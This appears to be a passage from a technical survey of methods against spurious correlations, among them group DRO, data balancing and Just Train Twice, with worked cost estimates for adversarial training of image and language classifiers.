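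Another safeguard is to inspect the edits before training on them. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a "teacher" accepts or rejects each edited image. The teacher can be a person, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, or a mask that marks the core feature. The experiments also include a teacher that decides at random, to check that any improvement comes from the teacher's judgement and not just from the extra images. The same control would also be useful to practitioners who train on counterfactual edits.

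## Training on the worst group, with and without group labels

Worst-group training requires knowing which examples contain the spurious feature, but it doesn't require editing that feature. It can therefore be used on chest X-rays from a hospital network, which records the site where each image was taken, even though nobody can remove the clues to the hospital from the image itself.

### One step of group DRO

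The simplest approach would be to find the worst group at every step and train only on that. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, so their version of group DRO shifts its emphasis gradually. It keeps a weight *q*<sub>g</sub> for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all, and draw an example from it.
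2. Compute the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
5. Update the model by gradient descent, multiplying the gradient by the group's weight.

In practice each step uses a batch of examples. If the batch covers every group, the two updates are

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h(\theta)}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

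where η<sub>θ</sub> is the model's learning rate. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights, η is 0.5, and the losses are as follows:

| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.051 | 0.263 | 0.18 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.568 | 0.392 | 0.26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.226 | 0.556 | 0.37 |
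| Waterbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.105 | 0.276 | 0.19 |

Each new weight is the product divided by the sum of the products, 1.488. Waterbirds on land now have 37% of the weight, compared with 1.2% in average-loss training. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, that group would have 97%. In a real run, the group's loss falls as the model learns from it, and other groups then gain weight. The multipliers accumulate, so a group's weight reflects all its losses so far.

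For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the model's parameters are averaged over *T* training steps, the averaged model's worst-group loss approaches the lowest possible value. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* and grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so going from four groups to 16 takes at least 16 times as many steps for the same guarantee. The bound is only a rough guide for deep networks, because their losses are not convex.

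Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron*, proved a guarantee for one non-convex case, a single artificial neuron trained on data with corrupted labels. Their algorithm gets within a constant factor of the best possible result under the worst weighting of the groups. It can also penalise weightings that depart from equal weights. With no penalty, the objective is the same as group DRO's. With a very large penalty, every group counts equally, which amounts to balancing the data. An update rule based on this work showed promise in tests on language-model pretraining, but the guarantee covers only a single neuron, which is far simpler than a deep network.

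### When the model fits every training example

A large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, so the worst group's loss is also close to zero, whatever the group weights are. The multipliers then stay near 1, the gradients vanish, and group DRO has almost no training loss left to reduce, even if the network has only memorised the training examples from the rare groups and fails on new ones.

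This happened when Sagawa and colleagues used standard settings. Both group DRO and average-loss training got at least 99% of the worst group right in training, and on CelebA both scored 41.1% on the worst group in testing. Stopping the training early changed the result completely:

| Dataset | Standard settings, average loss | Standard settings, group DRO | Early stopping, average loss | Early stopping, group DRO |
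|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

When a model can't yet fit all its training data, the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. After one epoch (one pass through the training data) on CelebA, a model trained on average loss classified 14.2% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 85.1% for a model trained with group DRO. Neither model had memorised the data, so test accuracy was no lower than training accuracy. Group DRO did reduce average accuracy, from 94.6% to 91.8%.

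A strong penalty on parameter size works the same way for the image networks. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on Waterbirds from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group. With the same penalty, average-loss training fell to 21.3%, from 60.0% under standard settings. Regularisation alone makes the shortcut's effects worse because it stops the network from memorising the exceptions but doesn't push it to learn the core feature. For the language model BERT on MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty didn't.

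Without such limits, group DRO can overfit the small groups it weights heavily. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) found that group DRO's worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds became unstable after about 100 epochs, while training accuracy stayed near 100%. They avoid this by applying group DRO only to the network's last layer.

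Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding *C*/√*n*<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the group's size and *C* is a constant to tune. With *C* = 2, the best value on the validation set, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A value of 4 was too large and hurt the large groups.

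The early-stopping figures exaggerate group DRO's advantage because one epoch is a poor setting for average-loss training. On CelebA, the gap in worst-group accuracy was 63 points with early stopping, 41 points when Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, and only 7 points (86.9% against 79.7%) when Idrissi and colleagues tuned them over a wider range of settings. But on MultiNLI the gap stayed between 10 and 12 points in all three comparisons, so the MultiNLI results are the firmest evidence for group DRO.

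### Fixed weights and balanced data

Group DRO changes its weights throughout training, and a simpler method would fix them in advance. *Upweighting* gives the groups equal total weight, usually by sampling each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared tuned versions of the methods and got these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Average loss | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
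| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Upweighting achieves most of the gain on the image datasets but does worse than average-loss training on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues suspect it overemphasises MultiNLI's rare group at the expense of the others. Weighting the groups equally ignores how hard each one is, so an easy rare group gets more weight than it needs.

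Better fixed weights might solve this, but in some cases none exist. Sagawa and colleagues proved that with convex losses, some fixed weighting always leads to the same solution as worst-case training. They also gave a counterexample with non-convex losses, which a choice between three models can illustrate:

| Model | Loss on example 1 | Loss on example 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
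| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Worst-case training selects C. If the first example has a fixed weight *w* and the second has 1 − *w*, the weighted losses are 1 − *w* for A, *w* for B and 0.6 for C. At least one of A and B has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no fixed weights select C. If the losses were convex, a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both examples, and C would no longer be the best choice.

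Even where good fixed weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. But the counterexample only shows what can happen in principle, and experiments on balancing suggest that it seldom matters much on the usual benchmarks.

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with upweighting and with *subsampling*, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and ran each combination five times. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which a model must tell whether an online comment is toxic and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

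| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Upweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Excluding MultiNLI, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling scores higher even though it keeps only 224 Waterbirds images, 56 from each of the four groups, which is less than 5% of the training set. Most of the images it discards repeat the spurious correlation, and the network had already learnt general visual features from ImageNet.

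In MultiNLI, by contrast, only about 7% of sentence pairs contain a negation word, the spurious feature. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better there because the feature helps with so few examples. Subsampling would cut the data from 206,175 pairs to 9,126, mostly by discarding pairs without a negation word. Upweighting keeps every pair and does hardly any better than subsampling, so the lost data can't fully explain group DRO's advantage.

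*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains why subsampling helps linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. This boundary depends on the most extreme examples. If extreme values are fairly common in the data, a larger group contains more of them and pushes the boundary towards the smaller group. Subsampling the groups to equal size corrects this shift.

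Balancing looks even better when there are more groups. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models on five image datasets. On UrbanCars, which has eight groups, sampling the groups equally gave 82.7% accuracy on the worst group, against 78.9% for group DRO. On SpuCoSun, which has 16, equal sampling gave 69.9% and group DRO 65.5%. Group DRO did better only on CelebA, by 0.8 points. It gave very different weights to rare groups of identical size, and Joshi and colleagues think that such imbalances lead it to overfit some of them.

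All the methods did worse on datasets with more groups. The difference between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points with four groups, about 10 with eight and 18 with 16. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of groups may not account for the whole increase.

Practitioners who lack group labels can still balance the classes, but the results depend on the method. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that upweighting the smaller class worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting to the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because the model trains on the same images repeatedly.

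Discarding examples from the larger class avoids the repetition, but it can remove the examples that matter most. Cutting the landbirds in Waterbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 landbirds on water instead of 184, and worst-group accuracy falls. Discarding helps on CelebA, because the larger class, people without blond hair, has about as many men as women. LaBonte and colleagues suggest discarding only part of the larger class and sampling the remaining data so that the classes appear equally often. This did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

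Balanced training doesn't guarantee reliable estimates of uncertainty. Some classifiers output a set of possible labels designed to contain the right one at a stated rate. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found that an ordinary model with one threshold for all groups included the right label for 89% of test images but only 51% of the worst group. A separate threshold for each group closed most of that gap under every training method they tried, without changing the model. Robust training mainly made the worst group's sets smaller, and only when each group had its own threshold.

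### Finding the groups from a model's mistakes

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but often nobody has recorded the spurious feature. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), practitioners then often have to label the data by hand or use a tool such as SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions a model relies on.

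Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's mistakes instead. If the model relies on a shortcut, it should mostly fail on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the average loss for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Repeat each of these examples λ times in the training data, and leave the others as they are.
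4. Train a second model on the enlarged data, again on the average loss.

The first model's training has to stop while the model still makes mistakes on the training data, because a model that fits all of that data produces an empty error set. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and less well with shorter or longer training.

The rates that Liu and colleagues report make it possible to estimate the error set for Waterbirds. The last column shows what would happen with λ = 50:

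| Group | Training images | Error set (approx.) | Share of data before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 21% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 14% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 44% |

A land background originally appears with a landbird 98% of the time, but only 60% of the time after the upweighting, so the second model gains much less from relying on the background.

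More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of waterbirds, which make up 23% of the training images. Removing these examples from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so they do contribute to the result. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The mix of groups therefore matters more than the individual images, and some of the gain comes from balancing the classes. Idrissi and colleagues found that upweighting the smaller class alone gave an average worst-group accuracy of 76.2% over their four datasets, compared with 74.1% for Just Train Twice.

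Liu and colleagues compared their method with two others that need no group labels for the training data. *CVaR DRO*, named after a measure of financial risk called conditional value at risk, minimises the mean loss of the share α of examples with the highest losses:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

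If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, this loss is at least as high as the worst group's loss, so reducing it protects every group without group labels. But the protection is very broad, and the hardest examples come from many groups.

*Learning from Failure* trains two models side by side. The loss for the first model emphasises examples that it already classifies with confidence, which reinforces any shortcut. The second model weights each example by

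$$\frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B + \log p_D}$$

where *p*<sub>B</sub> and *p*<sub>D</sub> are the probabilities that the first and second models give to the right label. If the first model gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.77. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8, it is 0.19.

The worst-group accuracies were as follows:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
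|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (with group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between average-loss training and group DRO. The share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments figure overstates how close the method comes to group DRO, because group DRO trained on four broad groups there while the test used 16 overlapping ones. Average accuracy fell, most of all on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

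CVaR DRO probably does worse because it reselects the hardest examples at every step. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 19% of the error set in Just Train Twice, but only 1% to 10% of the examples that CVaR DRO selected. At some points, CVaR DRO's selection included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by recomputing the Just Train Twice error set during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they recomputed it every 10.

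### Labels for the validation set

None of these methods needs group labels for training, but all of them need some for choosing their settings. Liu and colleagues tuned each method twice, once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once for average accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
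|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Settings that weaken a shortcut usually lower average accuracy, so choosing settings by average accuracy rules them out. It tends to favour longer training and weaker regularisation, which let the model memorise the rare groups. Idrissi and colleagues found the same problem in methods that train with group labels. When the validation set had no group labels, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

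The labelled set can be small. With 119 validation images from Waterbirds, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0%. These numbers are optimistic, because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. A random sample of 1,199 images, the size of the full validation set, would contain about 14 waterbirds on land if it had the training set's proportions. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on such a sample would be harder and noisier.

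Someone also has to know what the spurious feature is before they can label even a small sample for it. A hospital that has never suspected that differences between its scanners matter won't have a validation set with scanner labels.

### When the mistakes don't match the groups

Methods that infer groups from a first model's mistakes assume that this model learns the shortcut well before the core feature. Joshi and colleagues tested this assumption with two versions of SpuCoSun, a set of scenes with generated objects inserted. In the easy version, the spurious feature for recreational scenes is always a golf ball. In the hard version, it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so the network takes longer to learn it.

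When the network learns the spurious feature slowly, it relies partly on the core feature even early in training. It then gets some of the rare examples right, and the methods wrongly assign these to the common groups. Just Train Twice's score on the worst group fell from 63.5% in the easy version to 55.8% in the hard one. Spare, which also infers groups early in training, fell from 66.3% to 62.2%. EIIL, which divides the data so that a trained model's predictions are least consistent across the parts, rose slightly from 64.4% to 65.9%. Sampling the true groups equally gave 69.9% in the hard version.

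MultiNLI is a milder example. In Just Train Twice, its worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set, and the method closed less of the gap there than on any other dataset. LaBonte and colleagues say the method's central assumption may hold only with suitable class balancing, since worst-group accuracy can fall during training. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) note that any two-stage method passes errors from its first stage to its second.

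One response is to infer the groups from the model that is still in training. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short period of average-loss training. It then computes a prototype for each class, the average direction of its embeddings, and measures how much closer each example is to its own class's prototype than to the other's. It splits the data into two halves at the median of this measure. From then on, training penalises the model if adjusting its confidence would improve its predictions in either half. Rules that work equally well in both halves avoid the penalty.

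The median split keeps either half from becoming tiny, but it separates the groups only loosely. Even if all 240 Waterbirds images with unusual backgrounds landed in the same half, they would make up only 10% of it. The background would then match the bird 90% of the time in that half and always in the other, and the penalty would depend on that difference.

ProME averages 87.0% on the worst group, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. The comparison uses published results from experiments with different set-ups, so part of the gain may come from those differences. ProME removes the need for a separate first model, but it still needs a validation set with group labels to refit the last layer of each candidate model and to choose between the candidates.

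### Uncertain labels and changes within a group

Group labels can be wrong or ambiguous even when they exist. A Waterbirds background may show a beach with both sand and sea. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace the single label with probabilities. They train a small classifier to recognise the spurious feature, using the few examples that have group labels, and apply it to the rest. If it gives a beach a 60% chance of being water, 60% of that example's loss counts towards the water group and 40% towards the land group:

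$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_i Q_g(x_i)\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_g(x_i)$$

Here *Q*<sub>g</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that example *i* belongs to group *g*, and the last term adjusts for small groups. On CelebA, this method reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy with fewer than 1,000 group labels, compared with 88.7% for group DRO with more than 182,000. The accuracies are effectively equal, since results vary by about one point between runs.

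Lokhande and colleagues object to guessing group membership when the groups reflect sensitive information, such as gender or race, that people may have chosen to withhold. Their method, Worst-off DRO, assigns the unlabelled examples to groups in whatever way makes the loss highest, as long as the groups keep roughly the right sizes. If the true assignment is among those allowed, this loss is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss, so training lowers the bound. The group sizes have to come from outside information or from the labelled examples. Using the labelled examples is safe only if labels are missing at random, and people who withhold their gender may well differ from those who state it.

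Group DRO can keep most of its gain when the groups are based on a good substitute for the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues trained it on CelebA with a label for lipstick instead of gender, plus four irrelevant features such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with average-loss training under the same strong penalty. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, describes group-conditional DRO, which also weights individual examples within each group in case the groups don't capture the whole problem.

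Even when group labels are correct, a group may look different in use than it did in training. Small groups are especially at risk, since a few dozen examples may not represent the group's full range. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this on CelebA by including only blond men without glasses in the training set and only blond men with glasses in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data.

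Their solution combines worst-group training with adversarial training. At each step, the algorithm shifts an example's embedding slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights and the model using the shifted embedding. The perturbation budget for a group of *n*<sub>g</sub> examples is ε/√*n*<sub>g</sub>, so examples in smaller groups can be shifted further. On Waterbirds, the budget for waterbirds on land is nearly eight times that for landbirds on land. Changing the embedding instead of the pixels allows shifts in meaning that would need a large change to the image.

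The combined method scored 90.4% on the original CelebA data and 72.1% on the altered data. On a version of Waterbirds whose smallest group contained waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, it scored 93.7%, compared with 91.7% for group DRO. It still lost 18 points on the glasses test, so extra room around the training examples makes up for only part of what a small group lacks. Jo and colleagues could build these tests because the datasets record details such as glasses and species. They leave text, where such details are harder to label, to future work.

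## What worst-case training costs and how the cost grows with model size

The main demand of adversarial training is extra compute. A worst-group training run uses hardly more compute than an ordinary one, but the method needs group labels and many tuning runs. Which method needs fewer resources depends on model size, dataset size and whether the data already has group labels.

### Counting passes

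A *pass* is one forward and backward run through the model. Ordinary training takes one pass per batch. Adversarial training with *K* attack steps takes *K* passes to alter the inputs and one more to update the weights, so it needs *K* + 1 times as much compute. Huang and colleagues use 10 steps, which takes about 11 times the compute of ordinary training, and Mądry and colleagues use 7, which takes 8 times.

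This count is a little high. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, estimate computation with a common rule of thumb. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens (fragments of text), a forward run takes about 2*ND* arithmetic operations and a backward run about 4*ND*. About half of the backward work is computing gradients of the weights, which an attack step doesn't need. An implementation that skips them needs 4*ND* per attack step, so ten steps and an update take 46*ND*, or 7.7 times the 6*ND* of ordinary training. The choice of loss can add more computation. Huang and colleagues train with TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy on altered and unaltered images and so needs the model's output on both.

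Group DRO takes one pass per batch, like ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues measured a run-time difference of less than 5% between the two for the same number of epochs, because updating a handful of group weights takes almost no time compared with computing the loss and its gradient.

Two-stage methods take more compute than group DRO, and Just Train Twice takes more than the two ordinary training runs its name suggests. The first model needs only a short training run, but the second trains on an enlarged dataset in which Liu and colleagues repeat every misclassified example λ times. With about 258 misclassified Waterbirds images and λ = 50, an epoch grows from 4,795 images to about 17,400, or 3.6 times as many. A practitioner can compensate by training for fewer epochs, but then has to check that worst-group accuracy has not dropped.

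### Two bills for one model

A hypothetical example shows how differently these costs add up in pretraining and in fine-tuning. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model has 10 billion parameters, and its developer pretrains it on 2 trillion tokens.
- Fine-tuning uses 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times.
- One chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second and costs 2 dollars an hour.
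- Adversarial training takes 11 passes per batch, and group DRO adds 5% to the run time.
- A group label costs 10 cents, and each label covers 500 tokens.

Ordinary pretraining then takes 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 83,000 chip-hours. Ordinary fine-tuning takes 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or a little over six hours. In dollars:

| Item | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
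|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one run | 167,000 | 12.50 |
| Group DRO, one run | 175,000 | 13 |
| Adversarial training, one run | 1,830,000 | 138 |
| Group labels for all training examples | 400,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Group labels for 2,000 validation examples | 200 | 200 |

Adversarial training would add about $1.7 million to the cost of pretraining, which a large developer could afford. Labelling the groups would cost $400 million. Labelling would also be largely pointless, because a feature is spurious only in relation to a task, and nobody knows during pretraining which tasks the model will serve.

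In fine-tuning, labels again cost far more than computing. One adversarial run costs 138 dollars, while labelling the training set costs 10,000. Methods that need group labels only for validation avoid most of the labelling cost. These prices are invented, and the price of labels can vary widely. A hospital network that records the site of every X-ray gets those labels free, which makes group DRO almost as cheap as ordinary training. If a radiologist has to look for a chest drain in each image, 10 cents per image is far too low.

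The figure of 11 passes also depends on the attack being able to change the input in small steps, which is possible with pixels but not with words. Howe and colleagues mainly use *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), an attack that adds ten junk tokens to the end of a text. In each iteration, GCG runs the model forward and backward once to find promising replacements for single tokens, then tries 128 candidates and keeps the best.

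By the same rule of thumb, one iteration takes (6 + 128 × 2)*ND* = 262*ND* operations, or about 44 training passes. An attack of 64 iterations takes about 2,800 training passes. Attacking every fine-tuning example this way would raise the cost from $12.50 to about $35,000. Storing the computation for the unchanged part of the text reduces this cost, and attacks that perturb embeddings instead of tokens avoid most of it.

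### What labels and tuning runs buy

Even a dataset with perfect group labels may contain too few examples of the rare group to measure accuracy on it. If a model gets 80% of 56 examples right, the 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{56}} \approx 0.105$$

The model's true accuracy could therefore be 70% or 90%. Fifty-six is the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. The validation and test sets contain more of them by design, but someone who labels a random sample of real data has to label a great many common examples to find enough rare ones. If the rare group makes up 1.2% of the data, as it does in Waterbirds, the numbers are roughly as follows:

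| Examples in the rare group | 95% interval at 80% accuracy | Random examples to label |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | ± 21 points | 1,200 |
| 56 | ± 10 points | 4,800 |
| 246 | ± 5 points | 21,000 |
| 683 | ± 3 points | 58,500 |

Since the class labels already exist, labellers can look only at the class that contains the rare group. About 5% of the waterbirds are on land, so labellers would have to check about 13,600 waterbird images to find 683 on land.

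When a group is small, tuning also overstates the accuracy of the chosen setting. Suppose a practitioner tries 50 settings that all have a true worst-group accuracy of 80%, and measures each on 56 examples. If the errors were independent, the best setting would appear to score about 92%. In practice, all the settings are measured on the same 56 examples, so the errors are correlated and the overstatement is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. The reported accuracy therefore has to come from labelled examples that weren't used to choose the setting.

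The total cost of training is the cost of one run multiplied by the number of tuning runs. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues tried three settings for average-loss training and eight for group DRO, and they limited the second number to avoid favouring their own method. Idrissi and colleagues made a more thorough comparison, with 250 runs per method on each dataset. In the hypothetical fine-tuning example, 250 runs would cost about $3,300 with group DRO and $34,000 with adversarial training, which is no longer trivial next to the cost of the labels.

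### Cheaper attacks for image models

Researchers have tried two main ways to reduce the number of passes in adversarial training on images, one of which is to reuse gradients. A single backward pass can compute the gradients of the loss with respect to both the weights and the pixels, but the standard method discards one or the other at each step. *Free adversarial training* uses both by repeating the same batch for several passes in a row, updating the weights and altering the images a little further after each pass.

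If each batch is used for eight passes in a row and the number of epochs is cut by a factor of eight, training takes about as much compute as ordinary training. The drawbacks are that each alteration is slightly out of date, because the weights have changed since the gradient was computed, and that the model sees the same images several times in succession.

The other approach takes a single large attack step, so each batch needs two passes instead of 11. This works much better than it did for Mądry and colleagues when each attack starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, and the results are often comparable to those of the full search.

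But single-step training can fail suddenly, a problem known as *catastrophic overfitting*. Within an epoch or so, accuracy under a multi-step attack can drop from normal to almost zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or even rises. The loss surface becomes so sharply curved around each image that one large step along the gradient no longer leads to a harmful change. Training then in effect no longer uses worst-case images, and the training loss doesn't show the failure.

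The failure is more likely with larger perturbation budgets, but a budget too small to disrupt the spurious feature can strengthen the model's reliance on it. Practitioners can detect the failure by running a ten-step attack on 500 held-out images, which takes 5,000 passes. One epoch of single-step training on 50,000 images takes 100,000, so checking after every epoch adds about 5% to the training compute and lets the practitioner go back to the last model that passed the check.

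### The present state of large vision models

The best current results come from spending more on adversarial training. Huang and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10, where "under attack" refers to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 8 out of 255:

| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
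| 1 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer (ViT-B/2) | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |

The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. They help with robust overfitting, in which a model becomes less resistant to attacks on test images during long training even though its training loss keeps falling.

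The factor of 11 therefore understates the compute needed for these results. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set, then 2,000 epochs at 11 passes per image take 1.1 billion passes, compared with 10 million for an ordinary run of 200 epochs. Generating the 50 million images takes additional compute.

Training for longer isn't always the best use of compute. Doubling the epochs from 400 to 800 raised accuracy under attack by only 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues reached slightly higher accuracy, 64.1%, with 400 epochs by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations. The same addition raised the vision transformer's accuracy to 95.1% on unaltered images and 72.0% under attack.

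For ImageNet, which has larger images, Huang and colleagues adversarially train foundation models that other researchers have already pretrained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training therefore multiplies only the compute for this further training, not the far larger amount used in pretraining. Their vision transformer classifies 76.9% of unaltered images correctly, and 55.5% under attack with a budget of 4/255.

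Adversarial pretraining has also been done at web scale. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares several models that answer questions about images, including three built on the LLaVA design. The original LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training and resists image attacks poorly. FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 resists them moderately well. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 is the most resistant, and it had adversarial training during both the web-scale pretraining of its image encoder and the later tuning on instructions about images.

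A larger ordinary model may provide some robustness without worst-case training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. If both trends are logarithmic, as the study finds, it would take about 15,000 times as much data to match the effect of making the model ten times as large.

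Those attacks were random perturbations, masks, altered objects, image damage and changes of style. None of them used the model's gradients, so the results are weak evidence about resistance to PGD, but they are more relevant to spurious features. Data quality often mattered more than quantity. Some models, such as DINOv2, that were trained on curated datasets did better than others trained on much larger, less curated ones. Adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50s helped with changes in structure but not with changes in colour, which fits the earlier evidence that small perturbations leave broad areas of colour intact.

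### How the cost grows in language classifiers

Howe and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the cost of adversarial training changes with model size. They used Pythia, a family of open language models that all had the same 300 billion tokens of pretraining, and turned them into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. The adversarially trained versions ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of training they:

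1. Attacked 200 training examples with GCG, using the current model, and added the results to a pool.
2. Drew 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered, with a preference for recent attacks and attacks with a high loss.
3. Trained the model on those 1,000 examples.

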